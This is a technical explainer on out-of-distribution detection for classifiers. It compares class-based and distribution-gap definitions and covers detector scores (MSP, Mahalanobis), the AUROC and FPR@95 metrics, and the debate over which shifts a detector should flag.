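# What counts as out-of-distribution: new classes, distance from the training data, and the detectors built on each definition

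## What an out-of-distribution detector is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike those a model learned from. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes called the label set. An ordinary classifier always picks a class from its list, however odd the input. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without an added check it will name a dish. An OOD detector provides this check by flagging the inputs it takes to be OOD and passing the others, which it treats as in-distribution (ID), to the classifier.

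Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between in-distribution and OOD inputs. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, which can answer only "cat" or "dog", might receive an ordinary photograph of a dog, a pencil sketch of a dog, a photograph of a wolf and a photograph of an aeroplane. Which of these count as OOD depends on the definition used.

Under the class-based definition, an input is OOD if its true class is not in the label set. Under the distribution-gap definition, it is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the training data or lies far from that data. Under the failure-based definition, it is OOD for a given model if that model misclassifies it.

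| Input | Class-based | Distribution-gap | Failure-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | ID | ID | ID if the model answers "dog" |
| Pencil sketch of a dog | ID | OOD | ID if the model answers "dog" |
| Wolf | OOD | OOD by origin; by distance, it depends on the measure | OOD |
| Aeroplane | OOD | OOD | OOD |

Only the aeroplane counts as OOD under every definition, whatever the model predicts. The sketch is in-distribution by class, because it shows a dog, but OOD by distance, because it looks like nothing in the training set. No wolf appears in the training data, yet a wolf looks more like a husky than a husky looks like a tabby cat, so a measure of distance may well place it among the dogs. Under the failure-based definition, even the plain dog photograph is OOD if the model calls it a cat.

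### Two kinds of shift

The training distribution is a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ (for a photograph, all its pixel values) and their correct labels $Y$. It fixes how often each combination of input and label turns up. Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs of cats and dogs, but the training set is a finite sample from it. Later inputs come from a distribution $P'(X,Y)$, which may differ from $P(X,Y)$.

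Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves their correct labels unchanged, as when sketches replace photographs. The distribution of inputs changes, so $P(X) \neq P'(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$, the rule that connects pictures to labels, stays the same. Semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, such as wolves. Yang and colleagues write it as $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$ and note that $P(X)$ also changes, since new classes bring new pictures.

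The second formula alone is too broad because it also holds when dogs become twice as common, and a detector should not flag the extra dogs. The survey's text excludes this case by requiring that OOD inputs share no labels with the training data. The exact condition for semantic shift is therefore that $P'(Y)$ gives some probability to classes outside the label set.

### A score and a threshold

Both kinds of shift are differences between whole distributions, but a detector usually has to judge one input at a time. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) describes detection as a hypothesis test on a single sample, where the null hypothesis is that the input $x$ is ID. The detector computes a test statistic $T(x; f)$, usually called the score, from all or part of the trained model $f$. It rejects the null hypothesis when $T(x; f) \leq \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is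 the threshold. The test doesn't specify what OOD inputs are like, so detecting them depends on the choice of score. Two scores have become standard baselines.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the classifier's output. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, the logit $f_y(x)$. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The score is the largest of them. In the notation of *Igeood* (2022), a paper on another detector that also sets out the older ones:

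$$s(x) = \max_{y} \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}$$

The detector flags $x$ when $s(x)$ is at or below the threshold. Suppose the dog photograph produces logits of 1 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", which give an MSP of about 0.98. If the wolf produces 1 and 3.2, its MSP is 0.90, and a detector with a threshold of 0.95 would flag it. The score depends only on the gap between the logits. An aeroplane with logits of −6 and −2 therefore has the same MSP as the dog photograph, although both its logits are far lower.

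Softmax probabilities tend to be high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high for inputs that contain no digit. MSP can still work as a detection score if it is usually lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, and in their experiments it mostly was.

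The Mahalanobis score looks one step earlier in the network, at the features, the numbers that the network computes just before its classification layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start by running all the training images through the finished network and recording the feature vector $f(x)$ of each (here $f$ stands for features, not logits). They average these vectors within each class $c$ to get a class mean $\hat\mu_c$. Then they compute one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features spread around their class means and in which directions. A new input gets the score

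$$M(x) = \max_{c} \; -\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \, \hat\Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A score near zero means that the input sits close to some class. The inverse covariance is there to measure distance relative to the normal spread. Suppose there are only two features, uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the dog mean along the first feature scores −4/4 = −1. An image 2 units away along the second scores −4/0.25 = −16, because training images hardly ever stray that far in that direction.

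The argument for using features instead of probabilities is that a classifier's confidence keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary between classes, even beyond all the training data. An aeroplane whose features lie far out on the dog side of the boundary gets a high MSP but a very low Mahalanobis score. If the network computes dog-like features for the wolf, a detector using either score will accept it.

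### AUROC and FPR@95

To test a detector, researchers score a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs, then measure how well the scores separate the two sets, usually with AUROC and FPR@95.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more OOD than a random ID input. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, so AUROC doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

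FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. "Positive" here means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, and a lower score is better.

Suppose a tester has 20 ID photographs and 5 OOD ones. Eighteen of the ID photographs have an MSP above 0.95, and the other two score 0.80 and 0.60. The OOD photographs score 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55. The AUROC is the fraction of the 100 possible pairs of an ID and an OOD photograph in which the ID photograph scores higher. This happens in all 90 pairs that include one of the eighteen high scorers, in four pairs with the photograph at 0.80 and in one with the photograph at 0.60, so the AUROC is 0.95. To accept 95% of the ID photographs, the detector can reject only one, so the threshold goes just below 0.80. One of the five OOD photographs scores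 above that threshold, so FPR@95 is 20%.

If the two weak ID photographs score 0.52 and 0.50 instead, every pair that includes one of them is ranked wrongly, and the AUROC falls to 0.90. The threshold has to drop below 0.52 to keep 19 of the 20 ID photographs, so all five OOD photographs pass and FPR@95 is 100%.

Real detectors can also combine a fairly high AUROC with a high FPR@95, though the effect is milder. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as the OOD set. MSP reached an AUROC of 0.899, but its FPR@95 was about 67.5%, meaning that it accepted about two in three house numbers as ID at the working threshold. The plain Mahalanobis score did better, at 0.939 and about 45.5%. With a small adjustment to each input before scoring and a weighted sum of scores from several layers, it reached 0.991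 and about 3.6%. These results date from 2018 and cover only one easy-looking pair of datasets, so they are useful mainly for showing how much the two measures can differ.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs will flag about 50 ID inputs for every OOD input it catches, even with an AUROC close to 1. Because AUROC is a poor guide when one group is far larger than the other, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportions.

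Both numbers also require someone to first label the test inputs as ID or OOD. Flagging the pencil sketch counts as correct if the tester labeled sketches OOD, and as an error if the tester labeled them ID.

### Where the field came from

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is much older than the term "OOD detection". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to two 1970 papers, one by Chow and one by Hellman. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the input falls in a region where the model cannot tell the known classes apart, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data.

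MSP has the same form as Chow's rule, with the network's softmax output in place of the true class probabilities. It is therefore a test for ambiguity that researchers have used to detect novelty. This helps to explain the aeroplane with the confident "dog" label, because Chow's rule divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for "none of these". The Mahalanobis score comes from the other line of work, which some older papers called distance rejection.

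Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) brought novelty detection to neural networks. It identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of unreliable outputs, and tested a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. According to *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020), Bishop modelled the probability density of the training data and flagged any input whose log-likelihood fell below a threshold. After training on four classes, the method detected examples of a fifth. However, his inputs had only 16 dimensions, and the method can fail badly on images, for reasons covered in the discussion of distance from the training data.

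Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and trace the research back to the MSP baseline, which Hendrycks and Gimpel posted in October 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple score, along with tasks and measures for evaluating it, and invited others to improve on it. They asked whether a test example comes "from a different distribution from the training data", and chose similarly broad OOD data, only some of which contained new classes. In one test, they left five subjects out of a collection of newsgroup posts and tried to detect them (AUROC 0.75). In another, a classifier of film reviews as positive or negative had to flag reviews of consumer products (AUROC 0.95), which are also positive or negative. They treated detecting the classifier's own mistakes as a separate problem, but used the same score for it.

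Research on rejection and research on OOD detection have since moved closer together. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) formulates several reject-option models for settings with OOD inputs and proves that they all share the same class of optimal strategies.

### Neighbouring tasks

Several other research communities work on nearly the same problem under other names, and outlier detection is among the oldest. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) quote a 1969 definition of outliers, which "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that the definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or what counts as "markedly". Yang and colleagues sort the tasks by the kind of shift to detect, the number of ID classes, whether the system must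 also classify the ID inputs, and whether it has all the data from the start.

| Task | Shift to detect | ID classes | Must also classify ID inputs? | Data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, sensory | Covariate | Treated as one group | No | Training, then test | Defective parts on an assembly line |
| Anomaly detection, semantic; novelty detection | Semantic | One or several | No | Training, then test | Learn one handwritten digit, flag the other nine |
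| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | Training, then test | Learn six digits, classify them, reject the other four |
| OOD detection | Semantic, in most work | Several | Yes | Training, then test | Learn CIFAR-10, reject house numbers |
| Outlier detection | Either | Whatever the majority is | No | All at once | Clean stray images out of a dataset |

Researchers disagree about what counts as OOD. Yang and colleagues favour counting only new classes but allow exceptions, such as medical imaging. If only new classes count, open-set recognition and OOD detection are the same task, and the differences between them are largely habit. Open-set researchers split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers treat one dataset as ID and others as OOD. OOD researchers also often train on extra data, which the theory behind open-set recognition discourages.

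The distinction between open-set recognition and OOD detection has since become less clear. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that applied vision-language models such as CLIP, which matches images with text, to any of these tasks. They found none labelled open-set recognition. The open-set practice of splitting one dataset was instead being used in harder tests of OOD detection, and they concluded that the two fields had merged. The count covers only work with vision-language models, so it is weak evidence about open-set research on ordinary classifiers.

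## Drawn from a different distribution

The most literal definition of OOD data compares two distributions. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write $P^{tr}(X,Y)$ for the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and $P^{te}(X,Y)$ for the one in testing. Test data are ID when the two are equal and OOD when

$$P^{tr}(X,Y) \neq P^{te}(X,Y)$$

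Any difference is enough, whether in how common the inputs are or in how they relate to labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists several common cases:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Sketches replace photographs |
| Label | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Dogs become twice as common |
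| Concept | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Possibly $P(X)$ | A forum bans posts that it used to allow |
| Subpopulation | The mix of groups | The data within each group | More of the photographs come from one camera |

New classes also change the joint distribution, so wolves and aeroplanes qualify too.

The definition is still in use. Tamang and colleagues published their survey in an IEEE journal in 2025. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise most existing detectors but describe the task similarly, as finding points from a different distribution. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the definition for agents that learn by trial and error. The survey *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) instead ties OOD detection mainly to new classes.

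### Almost any new data qualify

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) includes an OOD test set of IMDb film reviews, 80% of them positive and 20% negative. The reviews are ordinary, and only the proportions have changed. The set is OOD under the literal definition, but a detector should no more flag these reviews than it should flag the extra dogs.

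Collecting new data carefully doesn't prevent a shift in distribution. Guillory (2021), in *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, points to studies in which researchers tried to replicate how the original data was collected, but model accuracy still changed substantially on the new test sets. One such set is CIFAR-10.1, which was built later to match CIFAR-10. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan use it as an example of OOD data in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. The differences are larger outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues mention scans from different hospitals, roads in different cities and speech in different accents, and call such shifts the norm.

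One problem with this definition is that any difference between the distributions counts, however small. Suppose the training data are numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new data have a mean of 0.01. With a million new values, a tester can estimate their mean to within about 0.001, which is precise enough to show that the sources differ. Yet a difference that small would harm hardly any application. With enough data, a tester can nearly always show that two sources differ, whether or not the difference matters.

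One remedy, taken up in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), is to count a shift only if it affects "the factors of interest" for the task. A familiar object against a new background is then ID for a model that classifies objects, but OOD for one that classifies scenes. This excludes a lot of harmless variation, but comparing distributions is no longer enough to tell whether data are OOD, because the answer also depends on the model's task.

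### One input or a whole batch

Another problem is that the definition describes a source of data, while a detector judges a single input. *Explanation Shift* (2023) explicitly defines OOD for whole datasets, calling a new dataset OOD if the distribution of its inputs differs from that of the training inputs. This doesn't tell us whether any particular input in the dataset is OOD. Tamang and colleagues also start from whole distributions, but then describe a single test sample as unshifted, shifted in its covariates or shifted in its semantics, without explaining what puts a sample in one of these categories.

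*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothesis test of whether a single input $x$ came from the training distribution $P$ or from some other distribution $Q$. This question is coherent for one input, but $x$ alone may provide very little evidence about the answer.

Suppose the training data come from $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other data come from $N(0.5,1)$. On the literal definition, every value from the second source is OOD, even 0, the most typical training value. A value of 4 from the first source is ID, although the training distribution produces a value that high only about once in 30,000 draws. A value of 0.25 is equally probable under both distributions, so whether it is ID or OOD depends on which source it came from.

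The best possible detector scores each value by how much more probable it is under the second distribution, $q$, than under the first, $p$:

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = e^{0.5x - 0.125}$$

This ratio grows with $x$, so the detector can simply use $x$ as its score and treat higher values as more OOD. Its AUROC is the chance that a random value from the second source exceeds a random value from the first. The difference between two such values is itself normal, with mean 0.5 and variance 2, so

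$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. No cleverer method can beat this, because the limit comes from the overlap between the two distributions. The detector even has an advantage that real ones lack, since its design uses the fact that OOD values run high. One that knows only the training distribution, and flags values far from 0 in either direction, reaches about 0.54.

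Now suppose values arrive in batches of 100, with each batch from a single source. Averaging each batch leaves the means at 0 and 0.5 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the two groups of averages barely overlap. For batches of $n$ values, the AUROC is $\Phi(0.5\sqrt{n/2})$.

| Values per batch | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 53% |
| 25 | 0.96 | 20% |
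| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.04% |

The sources are the same in every row. Someone watching a stream of data can be almost certain that it has shifted and still have little idea whether any one value came from the new source.

A detector that works on batches may not work on single inputs, and vice versa. One value of 8 in a batch of 100 otherwise training-like values moves the average by about 0.08, which is less than the average's ordinary spread, but a detector that scores each value separately would flag it. Averaging also works less well on mixed batches. If only ten of the 100 values come from the second source, the average moves by 0.05 and the AUROC drops back to 0.64. Averaging therefore helps detect a faulty scanner that alters every image, but does little to detect an occasional wolf among the dogs.

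Detecting a shift in a stream and detecting an OOD input are different tasks. The literal definition fits the first one.

### Two-sample tests

The standard tool for batches is a two-sample test. It compares a sample from the training source with one from the new source by computing a number that measures how much they differ. That number is then compared with the values it would take if both samples came from the same source. If it is larger than 95% of those values, the test rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions at the 5% level.

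Many methods first reduce each image to fewer numbers, because directly comparing thousands of pixel values is a weak way to detect a difference between two samples. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) tested this approach on several datasets with various changes to inputs and label proportions. Running the images through an already trained classifier and then applying two-sample tests worked best. Other methods train a new classifier to tell the two samples apart. If it beats guessing on examples held back from its training, the samples differ.

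Ginsberg and colleagues wanted a test that needs only a few new inputs. They start with an ordinary classifier, then train others to disagree with it on the new batch while still agreeing with it on the training data. This should reveal a shift because training data constrain a classifier's answers on similar inputs and leave it freer elsewhere. They run the same procedure on unseen ID data to learn how much disagreement to expect without a shift, and count a batch as shifted if it produces more. They tested batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs from CIFAR-10.1, from a set of medical images and from a table of heart-disease data, and report better results than earlier methods.

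Larger batches don't help detect every shift that the literal definition includes. When the forum changes its rules, the correct labels can change while the posts stay the same, so no test that uses only unlabelled posts can detect the shift.

Some changes to the inputs themselves also go undetected. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021, and Jaziri and colleagues restate, that if different inputs can receive the same score, some other distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. For example, dropping the minus signs from values drawn from $N(0,1)$ gives a distribution with no negative values. A detector that scores values by their distance from 0 produces the same distribution of scores for both, so its AUROC is 0.5 and collecting more scores doesn't help. The result rules out a detector that catches every difference in distribution with a single score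 of this kind, though the hidden distribution may never turn up in practice.

### Farquhar and Gal's four types

In their workshop paper *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise "difference-in-distribution" as a definition and separate four meaningful types of OOD data. The names below are theirs, but the explanations follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and the example datasets come from other researchers.

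- **Transformed distributions** consist of ID inputs after some alteration. An example is ImageNet-C, which Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, describes as ImageNet with synthetic corruptions. The pictures keep their original labels.
- **Related distributions** come from another source that has something important in common with the training data, such as its classes. CIFAR-10.1 fits here.
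- **Complement distributions** contain what the training distribution leaves out, such as pictures of butterflies for a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has no butterfly class.
- **Synthetic distributions** are artificial by design. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes datasets that researchers simulate from a chosen causal graph, so that they know exactly what has shifted.

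Farquhar and Gal worry that people will make progress on "OOD data" without realising that it holds only in limited cases. Good results on blurred photographs of dogs do not show that a method will work on photographs of wolves. If researchers describe the method only as "robust to OOD data", a reader could easily rely on it for both. Farquhar and Gal therefore offer a template for researchers to state the scope of the shift they have considered.

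Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two families of detectors on 14 pairs of English text datasets. Density methods, which flag text that is improbable under a language model, consistently did better when the shift was in background features such as style, while methods that use a classifier's confidence did better when the shift was semantic. A researcher who tested only one kind of shift would therefore have picked the wrong family for the other. Both families generally failed on a further group of datasets made up of deliberately challenging examples.

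More recent detectors have a related weakness. Jaziri and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and scored several kinds of OOD images with standard detectors. AUROC against ID images stayed high across the detectors, but the scores for different kinds of OOD image overlapped heavily, which made it much harder to tell the kinds apart. This matters when different kinds need different responses, such as cleaning up a corrupted image or retraining the model for a new class. The researchers' method, DISC, replaces the single score with many measurements from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. DISC can classify the type of shift as well as detect it.

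### Cases that fit badly

The four types overlap. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a large image dataset for OOD research, comes with 25 kinds of "synthetic" OOD data, but one of them is ID images with their colour channels shuffled, which are also transformed images. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) builds artificial OOD data by sliding two normal distributions, one per class, along the number line. This data is also both synthetic and transformed, but unlike the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the slide changes some of the correct answers. Some values that were more likely to belong to the upper class before the slide are more likely to belong to the lower class after it.

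Other cases are harder to classify. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) borrows a distinction from earlier work between diversity shift, where test inputs come from regions that training never covered, and correlation shift, where a misleading pattern in the training data changes or reverses. *ODP-Bench* (2025) gives an example of such a change in CelebA, a set of face photographs. Most people in the training data are blond women or black-haired men, while most in the test data are blond men. The photographs are unaltered, and the training data includes both blond hair and men. Similarly, no single input has to look unusual in the cases of the skewed film reviews and the forum's new rules.

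All of these could count as related distributions. But if "related" covers changed proportions, correlations and labelling rules, it includes most of what the literal definition did, and readers learn almost as little as before from a report of progress on "related distributions". The types seem more useful as prompts for describing a test than as a complete classification.

*Monitizer* (2024), a tool for evaluating detectors, divides OOD data more simply into "generated" data, made by distorting ID data, and "collected" data, taken from another dataset. Because this division depends only on how the tester obtained the data, it is easier to apply but doesn't specify what has changed. The tester must also judge whether a distortion is strong enough to turn an ID input into an OOD one, whereas under the literal definition, adding even the faintest noise to every image would be enough.

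Complement distributions require a different kind of decision, namely what to take the complement of. Jaziri and colleagues define OOD inputs as everything outside the ID part of the input space. This definition doesn't work when the ID distribution is $N(0,1)$, which can produce a value in any interval. Nothing lies outside it, so values from $N(0.5,1)$ could never be OOD. For a classifier, the label set offers a sharper boundary.

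## Outside the label set

The class-based definition takes the label set as its boundary, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, state it for a whole set of test data. If $\mathcal{Y}_{tr}$ is the set of training labels and $\mathcal{Y}_{te}$ the set of test labels, semantic shift occurs when the two sets have no member in common:

$$\mathcal{Y}_{tr} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{te} = \emptyset$$

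When test data falls outside the label set, every label in it had probability zero in training. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, uses the same formula.

The formula, read strictly, excludes most real data streams. For example, if dogs are a training class and wolves are not, a camera that records 999 dogs and one wolf still produces data whose labels overlap with the training labels. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) avoids this problem by defining OOD for single inputs. An input with true label $y$ is OOD when $y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{tr}$. By this definition, only the wolf is OOD, however many of each animal appear. The definition also depends on what an input shows, regardless of its source.

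A known class in an unfamiliar style therefore stays ID, as with the pencil sketch of a dog. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for OOD detection, gives the usual reason, that the classifier should be able to handle such inputs. But according to Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, the first work to consider covariate shift in OOD detection, in 2020, counted all covariate-shifted inputs as OOD, while a 2023 paper counted them all as ID.

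### A change in proportions

The common formula for semantic shift, $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$, is too weak because it can hold even when no new class has appeared. For example, it holds if 90% of the training photographs show cats and 10% show dogs, and the proportions later reverse.

This is a label shift. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* includes another example, a test set with the share of malware raised to 80% to imitate a period of high threat. A detector that rejected the extra malware as OOD would keep it from reaching the classifier that is supposed to catch it.

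Label shift can still cause errors. For example, if a blurred photograph is three times as probable among dog pictures as among cat pictures, the old proportions of 90% cats and 10% dogs give "cat" a probability of $0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 \times 3) = 0.75$. When the proportions are reversed, that probability is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 3) \approx 0.04$. A classifier that keeps the old proportions will label such photographs "cat" and will usually be wrong. The remedy is to correct its probabilities for the new proportions rather than reject the photographs.

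Some papers use the term "semantic shift" for something other than new classes. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, write it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same. Taken literally, this definition excludes the wolves, because pictures of new animals change $P(X)$. It fits the forum that changes its rules much better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term for both new classes and changes in what an old label means.

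### Ahmed and Courville's argument

Why should a detector care about new classes and ignore other changes? Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue for this against the benchmarks of the time. Researchers typically trained a model on the objects in CIFAR-10 and tested its detector on noise, scenes or house numbers. Simple image statistics are enough to tell these apart. Even two collections of object photographs differ in how people gathered them, so a detector can score well by picking up the quirks of each collection. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

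1. A model should be robust to non-semantic changes, such as a different camera or stronger image compression.
2. New semantic content, such as an unfamiliar kind of object, should be flagged.
3. The context, meaning the task, decides which changes are semantic.
4. Therefore, once the task is settled, a detector should flag semantic changes and nothing else.

Ahmed and Courville's example for the third premise is a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes, because scenes are defined by what they contain, but not for a model that recognises objects, because the bed is still an ordinary bed. If the kitchen lowered the object model's confidence in the label "bed", they argue, that model would be biased towards the settings it saw in training.

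The first premise is a good goal, but a model that should be robust may not be. If the dog classifier fails on most sketches, a detector that accepts every sketch gives no protection. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that some researchers want to detect covariate shift for this reason. The best reply is that rejecting a whole style also rejects the inputs that the model gets right. Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, trained a classifier on nine kinds of object from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It was right on 74% of the COCO test photographs and on 68% of clear photographs of the same kinds of object taken by visually impaired people. Rejecting everything from the second source would throw away 68 correct answers in every hundred to avoid 32 wrong ones. The balance would be different for a style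 on which accuracy collapsed, and something other than a detector that accepts that style would then have to catch the errors.

As for the second premise, rejecting an input with new content may discard useful information. "Some kind of canine" is a true and possibly useful answer for the wolf. *ProHOC* (2025) and *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) both assign an OOD input to a broader category in a tree of classes. But such a system still has to detect that no specific class fits before it chooses a broader one. The premise still holds if "flag" means only "detect" and doesn't specify the response. Ahmed and Courville themselves want a possible new species to prompt a request for expert help.

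The third premise doesn't settle which changes matter. Calling the task "object recognition", for example, leaves open whether a new breed of dog is a new kind of object, and one model may serve several tasks. Ahmed and Courville can answer that this supports them, since they criticise other researchers for skipping the question. Detectors that model only the density of the inputs, for instance, usually have no specified task, and without one there is no way to say which changes matter. Still, the premise gives testers no method for making that choice.

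The conclusion also has exceptions. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists medical image classifiers, privacy-sensitive uses, and game-playing systems that nobody expects to work in another environment. In these cases the model should answer only for inputs that match its training data, so a medical classifier should not answer for images from a new scanner. The survey therefore defines OOD inputs more broadly, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

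If Ahmed and Courville counted the scanner as a semantic factor in a hospital, "semantic" would mean little more than "relevant to the task", and their conclusion would be close to true by definition. If "semantic" refers to what a picture shows, "nothing else" is too strong. Their argument works best as an account of what a detector should look for in ordinary object recognition.

### How broad is a class?

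Before applying the class-based definition, a tester has to decide what the classifier is for, how broadly to read each label, and which things in a picture count towards its label. All of these questions come up with ordinary photographs.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine showing a picture of a cat to a classifier with two classes, "dog" and "vehicle". The label set contains no cats, so the cat should be OOD. But the network may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which works just as well on the training data. In that case, the cat is a new example of a known class, "animal", and the change from dogs to cats is a covariate shift.

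The training data are consistent with each of these readings. The photographs show dogs and vehicles, and the network receives the labels only as two numbers. Renaming the first class "animal" changes the cat from OOD to ID but leaves the data, the network and the cat's score the same, so a detector that depends only on these can't be correct under both names. The class-based definition uses the declared label, so the cat is OOD as long as the class is called "dog", whatever the network learned.

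Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky avoid such cases in their own test set. They use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard large dataset for image classification, as ID and look for OOD classes in its parent collection, ImageNet-21K. The classes in both come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each pair of ID classes, they find a broader category that covers both, then widen each ID class to the level just below such a category. If "dog" and "vehicle" were the only ID classes, the widened "dog" class would include cats, so cats could not be used as OOD examples. This makes the test cleaner but leaves open whether a cat is OOD.

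Broad categories cause a related problem because they can include both ID and OOD images. A picture labeled "frozen dessert" in ImageNet-21K might show sorbet, which is OOD, or ice cream, which is ID because "ice cream" is an ImageNet-1K class. Narrower categories are simpler, since all "pastry dough" is "dough" and therefore ID. *ImageNet-OOD* leaves out every category that contains an ID class or falls within one.

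WordNet doesn't record all of these relations. It has no link between "herbivore" and "cattle", although ImageNet's herbivore pictures include cattle, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed everything under "organism". *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, though most of its pictures show German shepherds. Comparing labels across datasets is just as risky. *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) points out that CIFAR-10 has the label "cat" where Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet, has "tabby cat". A tester who matched names would count tabbies as OOD. Ahmed and Courville noticed that researchers had been using Tiny-ImageNet as OOD data for CIFAR-10, although both contain dogs, cats, frogs and birds.

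Sometimes the names for a single class differ in scope. ImageNet's orangutan class has several names, including "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, which is the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the first name but not the second. Bitterwolf and colleagues decided that an OOD image must fit none of a class's names, so they don't count the Sumatran animal as OOD. This rule is cautious for a test set because it leaves out doubtful cases, but a deployed detector still has to handle them.

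The liger, a cross between a lion and a tiger, doesn't fit neatly into a hierarchy. It is OOD for a classifier whose only classes are lion and tiger, because "liger" is not in the label set. Ahmed and Courville say the classifier should give each class a probability of 50%. With two classes, 0.5 is the lowest possible MSP, so a detector using MSP would flag the liger. It would also flag an ID photograph of a lion so blurred that it could equally be a tiger. *Domain Feature Collapse* describes $1 - \text{MSP}$ as a baseline estimate of the probability that an input's class is missing from the label set. That estimate is 0.5 for both pictures, although someone looking at the blurred one could be nearly certain that it shows a lion or a tiger.

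### What is in the picture?

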